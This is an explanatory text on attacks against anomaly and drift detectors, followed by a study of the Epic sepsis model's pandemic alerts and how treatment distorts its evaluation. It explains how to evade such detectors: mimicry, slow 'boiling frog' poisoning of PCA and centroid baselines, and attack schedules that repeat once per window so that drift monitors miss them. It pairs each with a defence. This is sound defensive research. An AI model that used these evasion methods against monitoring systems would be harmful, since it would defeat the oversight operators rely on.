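The detector flags x if the distance is greater than a radius r. Kloft and Laskov chose a radius at which about one harmless request in 1,000 raised an alarm.

Operators of backbone networks, which carry traffic between cities, monitor traffic volumes instead of single requests. In 2004, Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed a detector for them based on principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. On Abilene, an American research network with 12 access points, traffic on different links rises and falls together in patterns, four of which capture most of the variation. The detector splits each new set of measurements into a part that these four patterns reproduce and a remainder. An evening peak increases traffic on many links in a familiar way, so it leaves a small remainder. A flood from one access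 point to another increases traffic only on the links along its route, which leaves a large remainder and triggers an alarm.

The method is hard to tune well in practice, even when nobody is attacking it. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues reached this conclusion in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* after examining a week of traffic from Abilene and the European network Geant.

### Looking normal

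An anomaly detector measures only some properties of its inputs, so a harmful input passes if those properties have ordinary values. In 2002, Wagner and Soto described such attacks, called mimicry attacks, on detectors that monitor the requests a program makes to its operating system. Fogla and Lee studied a version for network traffic, called polymorphic blending, in 2006. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) describes polymorphic blending as encrypting malicious traffic so that a detector cannot tell it from harmless traffic.

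Updating the baseline more often does not help against mimicry, because the baseline already describes ordinary traffic correctly. The defender has to measure a different property, ideally one the attack cannot work without.

Attackers have more trouble mimicking normal activity when the harm they want to cause requires unusual activity, as when flooding a server with enough traffic to overwhelm it. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, who study detectors for attacks on industrial equipment, note that attackers have difficulty causing much physical damage while evading a neural network that monitors the process. They suggest that an attacker who wants to do more damage may try poisoning the detector's training data instead.

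### Poisoning the baseline of a backbone network

Rubinstein and colleagues tested poisoning on the PCA detector with traffic recorded on Abilene in 2004. Their attacker wants to send a flood across the network and controls equipment or customers at the access point where the flood will enter. For a week beforehand, the attacker adds traffic along the same route. The detector learns the directions of greatest variation in the traffic, so the added variation pulls one of these directions towards that route. When the flood comes, the altered direction accounts for much of it, and the remainder may be too small to trigger an alarm.

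The team trained the detector on one poisoned week, then simulated a flood on each of 144 routes in each of the next week's 2,016 five-minute periods. They chose the two weeks in which the detector missed the fewest floods when it wasn't poisoned. The table combines their results with those in an earlier abstract by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*.

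| What the attacker knows | Average extra traffic on the route | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0% | 4% |
| Current traffic where the flood will enter | 4% | 8% |
| Current traffic where the flood will enter | 10% | 24% |
| All traffic, including future traffic | 10% | 38% |
| All traffic, including future traffic | 30% | over 90% |

No real attacker knows future traffic, and the team included that case to find the limit of the method. They also thought an operator would probably notice 30% extra traffic. The 24% figure is more worrying because the attacker needs to see only the traffic at their own entry point.

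Attackers can also poison the detector slowly, which Rubinstein and colleagues call a Boiling Frog attack. The operator retrains the detector every week after removing any traffic that the current version flagged. The attacker's extra traffic stays in the training data if it escaped detection, so the next version allows slightly more and the attacker can increase the amount again. In the 2008 abstract, raising the volume by 5% a week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of evasion.

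The 2009 study tested slow poisoning on simulated traffic that followed the same pattern every week. The team had six months of real traffic, but it changed so much that the detector worked inconsistently from week to week even without an attack. The simulation shows that slow poisoning can make a detector fail when its data are otherwise stable. It is weaker evidence about live networks, where ordinary drift might hide the poisoning or spoil the attacker's plan.

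### A baseline that resists outliers

The PCA detector is easy to poison because a few extreme values can dominate the variance. For example, five traffic readings of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a standard deviation of 1.6. If an attacker raises the last reading to 100, the standard deviation rises to 39.6. The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median, is 1 in both cases.

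Rubinstein and colleagues built their defence, ANTIDOTE, on this difference. It uses an existing algorithm, PCA-GRID, to look for the directions with the largest median absolute deviation. They also replaced the original alarm threshold, which was based on a normal distribution of remainders, because they found many more large remainders than that distribution predicts. ANTIDOTE fits a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values, and sets its scale with medians so that poisoned data have less influence on the threshold too.

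In an example with 35% poisoning, the main pattern learned by ordinary PCA shifted sharply towards the attacked route, while the one learned by PCA-GRID moved much less. The team reports that ANTIDOTE substantially reduced evasion on nearly all routes and performed about as well as the original detector when there was no poisoning. However, medians resist contamination only while most of the data are clean, and ANTIDOTE targets attacks that inflate variance, so it would not stop mimicry.

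### What it costs to move a baseline

Kloft and Laskov calculated how much hostile data an attacker needs to move the centre of a centroid detector, which accepts points within a distance r of its centre. If an attack lies 4r from the centre, the detector will accept it only after the centre has moved 3r towards it. Each hostile point sent to move the centre must also be accepted, so it can lie at most r from the current centre. The most effective point lies exactly r away, in the direction of the attack.

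If the detector averages all the data it has ever accepted, the first hostile point is one of n + 1 and moves the centre by r/(n + 1). The next moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. After k hostile points the centre has moved by

r · [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + k)] ≈ r · ln((n + k)/n).

The attacker therefore needs about n(e^(d/r) − 1) points to move the centre a distance d, a number that grows exponentially with d. Nelson and Joseph had reached this reassuring result in 2006.

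But it depends on the detector never forgetting anything. Suppose instead that the detector keeps a fixed window of n points and drops a random old one whenever a new one arrives. Each hostile point then moves the centre by r/n on average, however many came before it, so k points move it by about rk/n. With n = 1,000, the two costs are:

| Distance to move the centre | Hostile points if all data are kept | Hostile points with a fixed window |
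|---|---|---|
| 1r | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2r | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3r | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5r | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the old point nearest to the new one, which should preserve more of the variety in the window. The effort an attack required still grew only in proportion to the distance. With many features per input, this rule was almost as easy to defeat as random removal.

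When the detector keeps all its data, the number of hostile points needed grows exponentially with the distance the centre must move. This protects against large moves, but real attacks may not need them. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 kinds of exploit against web traffic from a German research institute, and the exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. By the formulas above, moving the centre 0.18r takes about 197 hostile points if the detector keeps everything and 180 with a fixed window, so keeping everything would have added little protection against these exploits. A long history still helps, because the number of hostile points needed rises in proportion to n. If the detector had accumulated a million points before the attack began, the same move would take about 197,000.

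These figures are for an ideal attack. In the experiments, the hostile requests could only approximate the ideal points, and the centre moved about half as fast as the theory predicted. Even so, no exploit required replacing more than 35% of the original data.

### When honest traffic pushes back

So far the attacker has supplied every new point. If honest traffic keeps arriving, it pulls the centre back. Let hostile points make up a share ν of new data, and let D be the distance that the centre has already moved. With a fixed window, a hostile point pushes the centre forward by r/n, and an honest one pulls it back by D/n on average. The two forces balance when νr = (1 − ν)D, which gives a ceiling:

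D = r · ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the centre by only about 0.05r on average, however long the attack lasts. Moving it by 3r requires 75% of the traffic. For one exploit against Microsoft's web server, the formula gave a critical share of 15.2%. In simulation, the attack succeeded when the attacker controlled 16% of the traffic and failed at 14%. Critical shares for the 20 exploits ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. An attacker would therefore have to send at least 55,000 of the requests to a site that receives a million a day, but 55 could be enough on a site that receives 1,000.

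The proof depends on honest traffic staying centred where it began and on the detector continuing to accept it. Ordinary drift towards the attack would move the detector's centre part of the way for the attacker. If the centre moves far enough, the detector starts to reject honest points, which then no longer move the centre back. This raises the false-alarm rate, so Kloft and Laskov suggest controlling that rate as a further protection.

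### Forgetting helps both sides

Keeping old data helps a detector resist poisoning but slows its response to drift. Suppose honest traffic shifts permanently by half a radius. A detector that began with 1,000 points and keeps everything needs 9,000 new points before its centre has covered 90% of the distance. With a fixed window of 1,000 points, it needs about 2,300. The fixed window therefore lets the detector follow honest change about four times as fast, but it also cuts the number of points an attacker needs for a 3r poisoning attack to about a sixth.

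Retraining from scratch each week, as in the Abilene experiments, discards all data older than a week. Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge that a detector cannot distinguish harmless drift from poisoning when the traffic itself is changing, because either can produce a series of acceptable points that move slowly in one direction.

Attackers can also target the process that decides when a detector updates. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) distinguishes poisoning during a stable period, which can cause a false drift alarm, from poisoning during a real change, which can slow or misdirect the detector's adaptation. If labels are scarce, hostile data can use up the labelling budget. Retraining only after an alarm saves effort, but it gives an attacker who can trigger alarms some control over when the detector learns.

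### Why monitors of total traffic miss a rare attacker

In the million-file example, malware was 1% of the files, so even a complete change in it could not produce a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance above 0.01. A similar limit applies to any drift monitor that watches all traffic for a small group of attackers. Let ε be the share of inputs that are attacks. For any feature or score, let H(v) be the share of harmless inputs at or below the value v, and A₀(v) and A₁(v) the same share among attacks before and after the attackers adapt. If harmless inputs and ε stay the same, the two distributions that the monitor compares are

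F₀(v) = (1 − ε)H(v) + εA₀(v) and F₁(v) = (1 − ε)H(v) + εA₁(v).

The harmless parts cancel, so F₁(v) − F₀(v) = ε[A₁(v) − A₀(v)]. The difference in brackets cannot exceed 1 in absolute value, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between F₀ and F₁, is at most ε, even if the attackers change their behaviour completely.

With two samples of n inputs each, the usual two-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the distance exceeds about √(3.69/n). A distance of 0.01 therefore requires about 37,000 inputs in each sample, or about 30,000 under the slightly looser limit that Khan and Sadaoui give. If attacks are 0.1% of inputs, each sample needs about 3.7 million inputs.

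With samples that large, ordinary weekend traffic can also trigger an alarm. If 2% of traffic moves from one service to another, the distance can reach 0.02, twice the largest value the attackers could cause. If an operator raises the threshold enough to prevent these weekend alarms, the detector will also miss the attackers.

### Streams that change without an alarm

*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) identifies which changes escape a monitor however much data it collects. Most monitors compare the data in two time windows, and they cannot detect a change if both windows always contain the same mixture of data.

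Take a monitor that compares the last 24 hours with the 24 hours before. An attacker who is active from two to three every morning contributes one hour to each window, wherever the windows begin, so their contents match. The distribution changes all the time, but the comparison finds nothing. Hinder and colleagues prove that this holds for any statistical distance, since two identical mixtures have a distance of zero under all of them. The choice of windows determines what can hide:

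| What the monitor compares with recent data | Changes that stay hidden |
|---|---|
| The window just before, of the same length | Patterns that repeat once per window |
| A fixed early period | Patterns that repeat once per window and have the same average as the early period |
| All data so far | Changes within the initial period only, with a constant distribution afterwards that matches its average |

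These results assume that the monitor checks after every input. If it checks only after each block of data, it can also miss any change that averages out within a block.

Hinder and colleagues tested the theory on artificial streams of 1,000 points, running each combination of stream and monitor 500 times. With a fixed reference period of 100 points, a repeating stream produced no alarm. In the middle 80% of runs, the smallest p-value in the stream was between 0.28 and 0.63, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. When they lengthened the reference period to 150 points, the same stream gave p-values of practically zero. The theory predicted the outcome in all but one combination.

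The blind spots can be useful. Demand in a water network follows a daily and weekly rhythm, and engineers want an alarm for leaks but not for the usual change in demand at weekends. Hinder and colleagues found that one-day windows picked up weekends, while one-week windows ignored them and mainly found the leak. By the same logic, an attacker who keeps to a weekly rhythm would be harder to find with one-week windows.

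An attacker who follows a regular schedule may still be detected at the start. When the first attack enters a 24-hour window, the preceding window contains none, so the monitor may detect the change unless the attacks began before monitoring did. Hinder and colleagues also warn that hidden streams may be numerically unstable, which would make them hard to maintain in practice. The constructions assume control over the timing of the whole change, and the paper reports no case in which a real attacker used one.

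Combining monitors closes many of the gaps, because a change then goes undetected only if every monitor misses it. A daily pattern escapes 24-hour windows but not 25-hour ones, and on a long stream, only a pattern that repeats every hour would escape both. Combining windows does not help, though, if the measure cannot detect the change. A monitor that tests each feature separately will miss a change in how features occur together. For example, if short connections and large transfers each remain as common as before, but the large transfers now happen over the short connections, no single-feature test will detect the change.

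### Fooling the classifier and the monitor together

An attacker may have to get past a classifier and a drift monitor at once. Acharya and Zhang (2026) tried this in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*. They trained a neural network on 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless Windows programs, each described by 2,381 numbers, and it was more than 95% accurate. They then altered the numbers for malicious programs so that the network would classify the programs as harmless, and measured how much the network's scores changed.

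When each feature could change by at most 0.0005 standard deviations, 3.1% of the altered malware passed as harmless. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the scores before and after the changes was 0.018. Adding a penalty for moving far from the original values reduced this distance to 0.012 and left the evasion rate almost the same. With a limit of 0.1 standard deviations and no penalty, 72% of the malware passed, but the average population stability index reached 0.51, above the usual alarm level of 0.2.

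The quiet version of the attack probably achieved little. Acharya and Zhang count every altered malicious program that the network classifies as harmless, including any it would have missed anyway. A network with this accuracy could easily miss 3% of malicious programs without an attack. Increasing the permitted change tenfold, to 0.005 standard deviations, also left the rate at 3.1%, which would be odd if the alterations were causing the misses.

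The attack also assumed full access to the network's internal workings, and it changed lists of numbers without producing working programs. Many features of a file are counts or sizes, which an attacker probably could not change by such tiny amounts.

In another respect, the experiment made the monitor's task too easy, because it compared the scores of malware alone before and after the attack. A deployed monitor receives mostly harmless files, without labels showing which are malicious. If malware made up 1% of the files, even the attack that evaded the network 72% of the time could change the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance by at most 0.01. So the more detectable attack might go unnoticed in practice, if someone could carry it out with real files.

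Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) assume a weaker attacker in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. Their attacker knows a tenth of the defender's training data and can only increase a file's feature values, because reducing them might break the program. In one of their two datasets, this left 17 of 2,381 features that the attacker could change. The defender combines a classifier with a system, either CADE or Transcendent, that selects the 500 most unusual files for an analyst. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the file harmless and the file is not among the 500.

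Larger changes to a file usually make it easier to fool a classifier, but when the classifier was combined with CADE, they eventually lowered the attacker's success rate. They moved files past the classifier's boundary but also far from the centre of the harmless class, so CADE selected them for inspection. Transcendent was weaker against these changes because it judged files by their distance from a boundary, and a file far out on the harmless side could look typical. The attacker's best strategy therefore depended on which system the defender used, so keeping that choice secret may give the defender some protection.

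### Defences that limit what the detector learns

A frozen reference is the simplest protection against slow poisoning. The operator saves some early data, never updates it, and compares each new baseline with it as well as with the previous baseline. If an attacker raises traffic by 5% a week, each week differs only slightly from the last, but after ten weeks traffic is 63% above the reference. The results of Hinder and colleagues imply that comparison with a fixed reference will detect a lasting shift in the average if there are enough data. But ordinary changes in traffic accumulate too, so the alarm will eventually sound without any attack, and someone must then examine recent data before approving a new reference. If the attacker was already active when the operator collected the reference, the reference itself contains poisoned data.

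Operators can also vet the data before the detector learns from them, but checking labels is not enough. In the poisoning experiments by Yang and colleagues, the defender labelled every new training file correctly. The attacker submitted harmless files with an added pattern so that the classifier would associate the pattern with harmless software. In some tests, submitting more of these files reduced the attacker's success rate, because CADE learned to place files with the pattern further from the harmless centre.

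Automatic filters that discard unusual training data also have limits. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed three poisoning attacks to get past such filters and concluded that defenders need more robust methods. Operators can also cap the share of training data that any one source contributes. Under Kloft and Laskov's formula, an attacker held to 2% of the training data can move a centroid by only about 0.02r. The cap works only if the operator can recognise when many accounts or addresses belong to the same attacker.

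Another approach is to withhold some informative features from the model that makes decisions. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) trains a second model on such features to detect attacks. An attacker who learns to fool the first model may not know which features the second uses, so the two models' predictions begin to disagree. In tests, disagreement jumped when the attack began, and the system detected attacks about as well as a monitor that tracked errors, while needing fewer labels. An attacker who imitated harmless inputs on all the features would cause no disagreement.

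Monitoring subgroups separately can make changes in rare attacks easier to detect. Suppose attacks are 1% of traffic overall but 20% of the traffic from newly created accounts. Within that group, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance can reach 0.2 instead of 0.01, and a complete change in the attacks could raise an alarm with about 92 inputs per sample instead of 37,000. The operator has to guess the right group, however, and testing many groups produces more false alarms. With 100 groups at the 5% level, about five will raise an alarm in each round by chance. Dividing the 5% among the groups corrects for this but raises the requirement to about 207 inputs per sample, still far below 37,000. Attackers can respond by spreading their traffic over many groups or using older accounts, so the operator has to revise the groups as the attacks change.

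## A sepsis alarm in hospitals during the pandemic

A sepsis detector can become less reliable when the patients change, even though they don't try to evade it. As COVID-19 patients filled American hospitals in spring 2020, the Epic Sepsis Model began producing far more alerts. The University of Michigan's hospital responded by switching them off. Staff noticed the problem within weeks because alerts increased, unlike in the million-file example, where the failing malware detector produced fewer. It is harder to tell whether the sepsis model had become less accurate, partly because doctors act on alerts and so change the outcomes that would show whether the alerts were right.

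### What the model predicts and how its alerts reach staff

By 2018, Epic Systems' electronic health record software included a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic built the model on data from 405,000 hospital encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model uses penalized logistic regression, in which a penalty keeps each input's weight small unless the training data strongly support a larger one. It multiplies each input by its fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 100. A fever of 39°C therefore adds the same amount to the sum whatever its cause.

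Aquino (2019), writing for the pathology magazine *CAP Today*, described how Saint Louis University Hospital used the model. Every 15 minutes, the software collected data from each patient's record:

- age and other demographic details
- temperature, heart rate and breathing rate
- chronic conditions such as diabetes and heart failure
- feeding tubes and intravenous lines
- blood results such as white-cell counts and creatinine, which indicates how well the kidneys work
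- drugs.

A score of 6 or more in the emergency department, or 8 or more on a ward, triggered a pop-up alert in the record. The clinician could open a set of standard sepsis orders, or note that the symptoms didn't fit, that the patient needed further assessment, or that treatment was already under way. Staff responded to roughly 50% to 60% of alerts within 30 minutes.

The hospital's previous alert used a simple checklist of vital signs and white-cell counts, and nearly every patient triggered it. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the company's director of nursing cites an internal analysis in which Epic's model flagged 27% fewer patients than such checklists.

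### A weak detector before the pandemic

Wong and colleagues compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 adults, who had 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen stay with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen stay without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

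At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), about 12% of which involved sepsis. It caught 33% of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709, and it flagged about 17% of the stays without sepsis. Only 183 of the cases it caught involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so in most of the others an alert was of little use.

Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That would reduce false alarms, but it could only increase missed cases, and the model already missed two in three. A stronger reply is that the two sides defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing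 codes, which he considers too imprecise to be clinically useful.

At other hospitals, the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to tests cited in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). One possible reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotics as an input, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the doctor learns nothing new from a score that rises afterwards. In one earlier evaluation, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began.

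The Michigan data end before the pandemic, so COVID-19 can't explain the low detection rate. A monitor that used this rate as its baseline could have detected no drift while the model kept missing two in three cases.

### More alerts from fewer patients

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. The study used a threshold of 6, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the data to the first COVID-19 case.

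| Week beginning | Patients in hospital each day | Alerts each day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the fifth, the number of patients fell by 35% while the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many relatively healthy patients, but that can explain only part of the rise in the alert rate. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced 953 alerts a day, a rate of 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients with higher scores than those the hospitals had treated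 before.

Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported too many alerts, and the hospital had a committee governing clinical AI that could act on such complaints. Nothing in the study's account suggests that the software gave any warning of a problem. It kept calculating scores and sending alerts as before, and people concluded that something was wrong from the amount of work it was causing them.

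The nurses' complaints established that the alerts had become a burden, but not that more of them were wrong. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy in this study. Many of the new patients were in real danger, and more than a quarter of those hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. There are two ways to read the extra alerts:

If the target is sepsis from bacterial infection, COVID-19 probably caused concept drift. Fever and fast breathing were signs of bacterial infection in the training data, but in April 2020 they were often signs of the virus. If the target is organ failure from any infection, many of the extra alerts may have been correct, but they could still have been unhelpful because hospitals had designed much of their response to sepsis around bacteria. Switching the alerts off was reasonable under either definition because staff could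 not keep up with them.

A drift monitor might not have been much faster than the nurses. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between old and new scores is at least as large as the change in the share of patients above the threshold. Averaged across the 24 hospitals, that change was 0.06 in the third week after the first case and 0.11 in the fourth. If a hospital compared one day's scores for 1,000 patients with an equally large baseline, the test would detect drift only when the distance exceeded about 0.061. Given these averages, the monitor could have failed to raise an alarm until the fourth week, when Michigan paused the alerts. A larger sample would have triggered the alarm earlier, but it would not have shown whether the sepsis alerts were wrong.

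### How treatment changes the evidence

Hospitals can check a sepsis model by seeing which patients develop sepsis, but only while nobody acts on its scores. Once staff respond to alerts, some flagged patients receive early treatment and never develop sepsis. Their records show an alert but no sepsis, which looks like a false alarm.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would develop sepsis if not treated early. The model flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100. Early treatment then prevents sepsis in 40 of those 80.

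| | Nobody acts on alerts | Staff act on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 150 | 150 |
| Sepsis cases in the records | 100 | 60 |
| Flagged cases | 80 | 40 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent detection rate | 80% | 67% |
| Apparent share of alerts that are real | 53% | 27% |

The model is the same in both columns, but in the second it helped prevent 40 cases. If early treatment always worked, the only sepsis cases in the records would be the 20 that the model missed, and its apparent detection rate would be zero.

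Alerts can also make a sepsis model appear more accurate than it is. Many studies count a patient as having sepsis if a doctor ordered antibiotics and a culture (a test for bacteria in blood or another body fluid) around the time the patient's organs began to fail. An alert may prompt both orders, in which case the patient meets the definition partly because of the alert. Wong and colleagues acknowledged this risk in their 2026 study. They were reassured that the share of patients with sepsis had stayed close to its historical level, but prevented cases and extra diagnoses could have cancelled each other out.

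A high AUC after deployment can even accompany harm. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors withhold treatment because of the prediction, and the patient dies. The prediction is recorded as correct, but it may have caused the death. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) analyses this problem mathematically and concludes that a falling AUC can be a sign that a model is helping. It suggests reading results such as the 2021 Michigan validation with this in mind.

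Prevented cases probably don't explain most of Michigan's result, however. The model caught 843 of 2,552 recorded cases. Its true detection rate could have been 60% only if alerts had prevented about 1,720 more cases, since (843 + 1,720)/(2,552 + 1,720) is 0.6. In that case, 28% of the apparent false alarms would have been prevented cases. In the 2026 study, the original model also did worse than its replacement at four health systems where its scores ran in the background and triggered no alerts.

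### Retraining on altered records

Retraining usually helps malware detectors keep up with drift, but it can make a hospital model worse because the new training data include patients whom the old model helped to save. The signs that once predicted death now often precede recovery, so a model trained on these records underestimates the risk such patients would face without help.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated this with 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston, varying how often clinicians acted on a prediction and how well the resulting treatment worked. Two of the models predicted death and acute kidney injury. The team fixed the detection rate at 90% and measured specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag.

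| What the simulated hospital did | Effect |
|---|---|
| Used a model for predicting death, then retrained it once | Specificity fell by 9% to 39% |
| Used a kidney-injury model, then built a new model for predicting death | The new model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower |
| Used both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The second result means a hospital can damage a model's training data before anyone builds the model. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the records no longer show the original relation between a patient's condition and the risk of dying.

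These effects are simulated, and their size depends on assumptions about clinicians and treatment that hospitals can rarely check in advance. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case, and they conclude that hospitals may need to record when a model has been used. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends a system for tracking every patient whose care a prediction has affected. Such a log would let a hospital identify the altered records, but it wouldn't show what would have happened without the alert.

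### Estimating what would have happened without alerts

The cleanest solution is to hide the model's output for a random group of patients and measure accuracy in that group. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) object in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that this becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the alerts, because patients without them may receive worse care. Tracking overall patient outcomes avoids that objection but doesn't isolate the model's performance. Outcomes can stay the same because doctors ignore accurate alerts or have no effective treatment, and they can improve because of the season.

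Ansari and colleagues propose a correction. Let D stand for the outcome, A for an alert and Ā for no alert, and let CE be the change in the outcome's overall frequency caused by using the model. If the model affects care only through its alerts, then

true share of alerts that are real = P(D|A) − CE/P(A)

true detection rate = 1 − P(D|Ā)P(Ā)/(P(D) − CE).

In the example of 1,000 patients, alerts reduced the frequency of sepsis from 10% to 6%, so CE is −0.04. The recorded share of real alerts is 40/150, or 0.27. The correction adds 0.04/0.15, also 0.27, which restores the original 53%. The 20 missed cases are 0.02 of all patients. Dividing 0.02 by 0.06 + 0.04 gives a miss rate of 0.2, so the true detection rate is 80%. The share of unflagged patients who stay free of sepsis needs no correction, because alerts haven't changed their treatment.

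A hospital has to estimate CE because its records don't show it directly. It estimates how much the treatment reduces risk among the patients who receive it, multiplies that by the share of patients treated, and compares the result before and after the model's introduction. If nobody in the example received early treatment before, and all 150 flagged patients do now, the treatment reduced their risk from 53% to 27%. Multiplying that reduction by the 15% of patients treated gives the required 0.04.

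In simulations where the probability of treatment rose by 0.16, the recorded detection rate was off by about 40% and the recorded share of alerts that were real was off by about 65%, while the corrected figures stayed close to the truth. This is encouraging, but the simulations were set up to meet the conditions the method needs. In a real hospital, sicker patients are more likely to receive treatment, and the estimate is wrong if the records omit something that affects both treatment and outcome. No test can rule out such an omission. The method also assumes one prediction per patient or stay, whereas the Epic model updates its score every 15 minutes.

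### The revised model

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It replaces the single weighted sum with a large set of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. Epic told Wong and colleagues that by August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 organizations were still using the original. Michigan, which had paused the original model's alerts in 2020, later turned them back on and used them until it switched to the new version.

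The 2026 study tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. At each one, it used the threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the test.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
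| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the original at every site and on every measure. At Michigan, it caught 60% of cases with a false-alarm rate of 17%. The original caught 33% in the 2021 study, with about the same false-alarm rate. The two studies defined sepsis differently and covered different groups of patients, so this comparison is only approximate.

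A hospital also can't simply copy another's alarm threshold. An alarm threshold of 14 at Michigan gave the same detection rate as a threshold of 37 at Emory. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

The last row of the table covers patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using scores from that period, so the researchers excluded these patients. Epic's advice resembles abstention, because the model provides no usable score when an important input is missing. But counting the excluded patients as missed would reduce the detection rate at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. Some of them probably already had sepsis when they arrived, so a prediction would have come too late.

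### Checking for drift in working hospitals

Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the northeastern United States, tested the revised model for almost six months in 2024 without showing the scores to staff, so treatment prompted by alerts could not distort the results. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports on 198,494 encounters. The team calculated accuracy every week and found no drift.

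The test covered only one spring and summer, so it gives little evidence of how the model would perform over several years or in another pandemic. A hospital also cannot keep using this method after it turns the alerts on. The four health systems in the other 2026 study could not test both versions silently because their staff already depended on the alerts.

Dutta and colleagues also found that measured accuracy depended heavily on the definition of sepsis. The same scores gave an AUC of 0.85 under one definition, 0.89 under a second and 0.94 under a third. A hospital that changed its definition between two evaluations could therefore measure a change in accuracy even if the model and the patients had stayed the same. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms under the second definition, the model caught 82% of cases and flagged 21% of encounters, but only about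 one in nine flagged encounters involved sepsis.

Other hospital studies monitor inputs, which are available sooner than diagnoses. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) compared hospital data over rolling 14-day windows. Its monitor detected changes in how often one hospital ordered blood tests for clots and heart failure, but it detected no shift when two hospitals replaced their test for heart damage with a more sensitive one. An equipment log would have listed the new heart test but might not have shown the changes in how often doctors ordered the other tests. The study also found that models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but not the other way round.

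Even a monitor with prompt and correct labels can miss the problem if it tracks the wrong measure. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) took a model trained on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on records from 2018 to 2023. The model's AUC rose slightly, from 0.860 to 0.875, but the average daily error in the number of beds it predicted rose from 0.04 to 7.42. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so if the model underestimates every patient's risk by the same proportion, the AUC stays the same but the hospital prepares too few beds.

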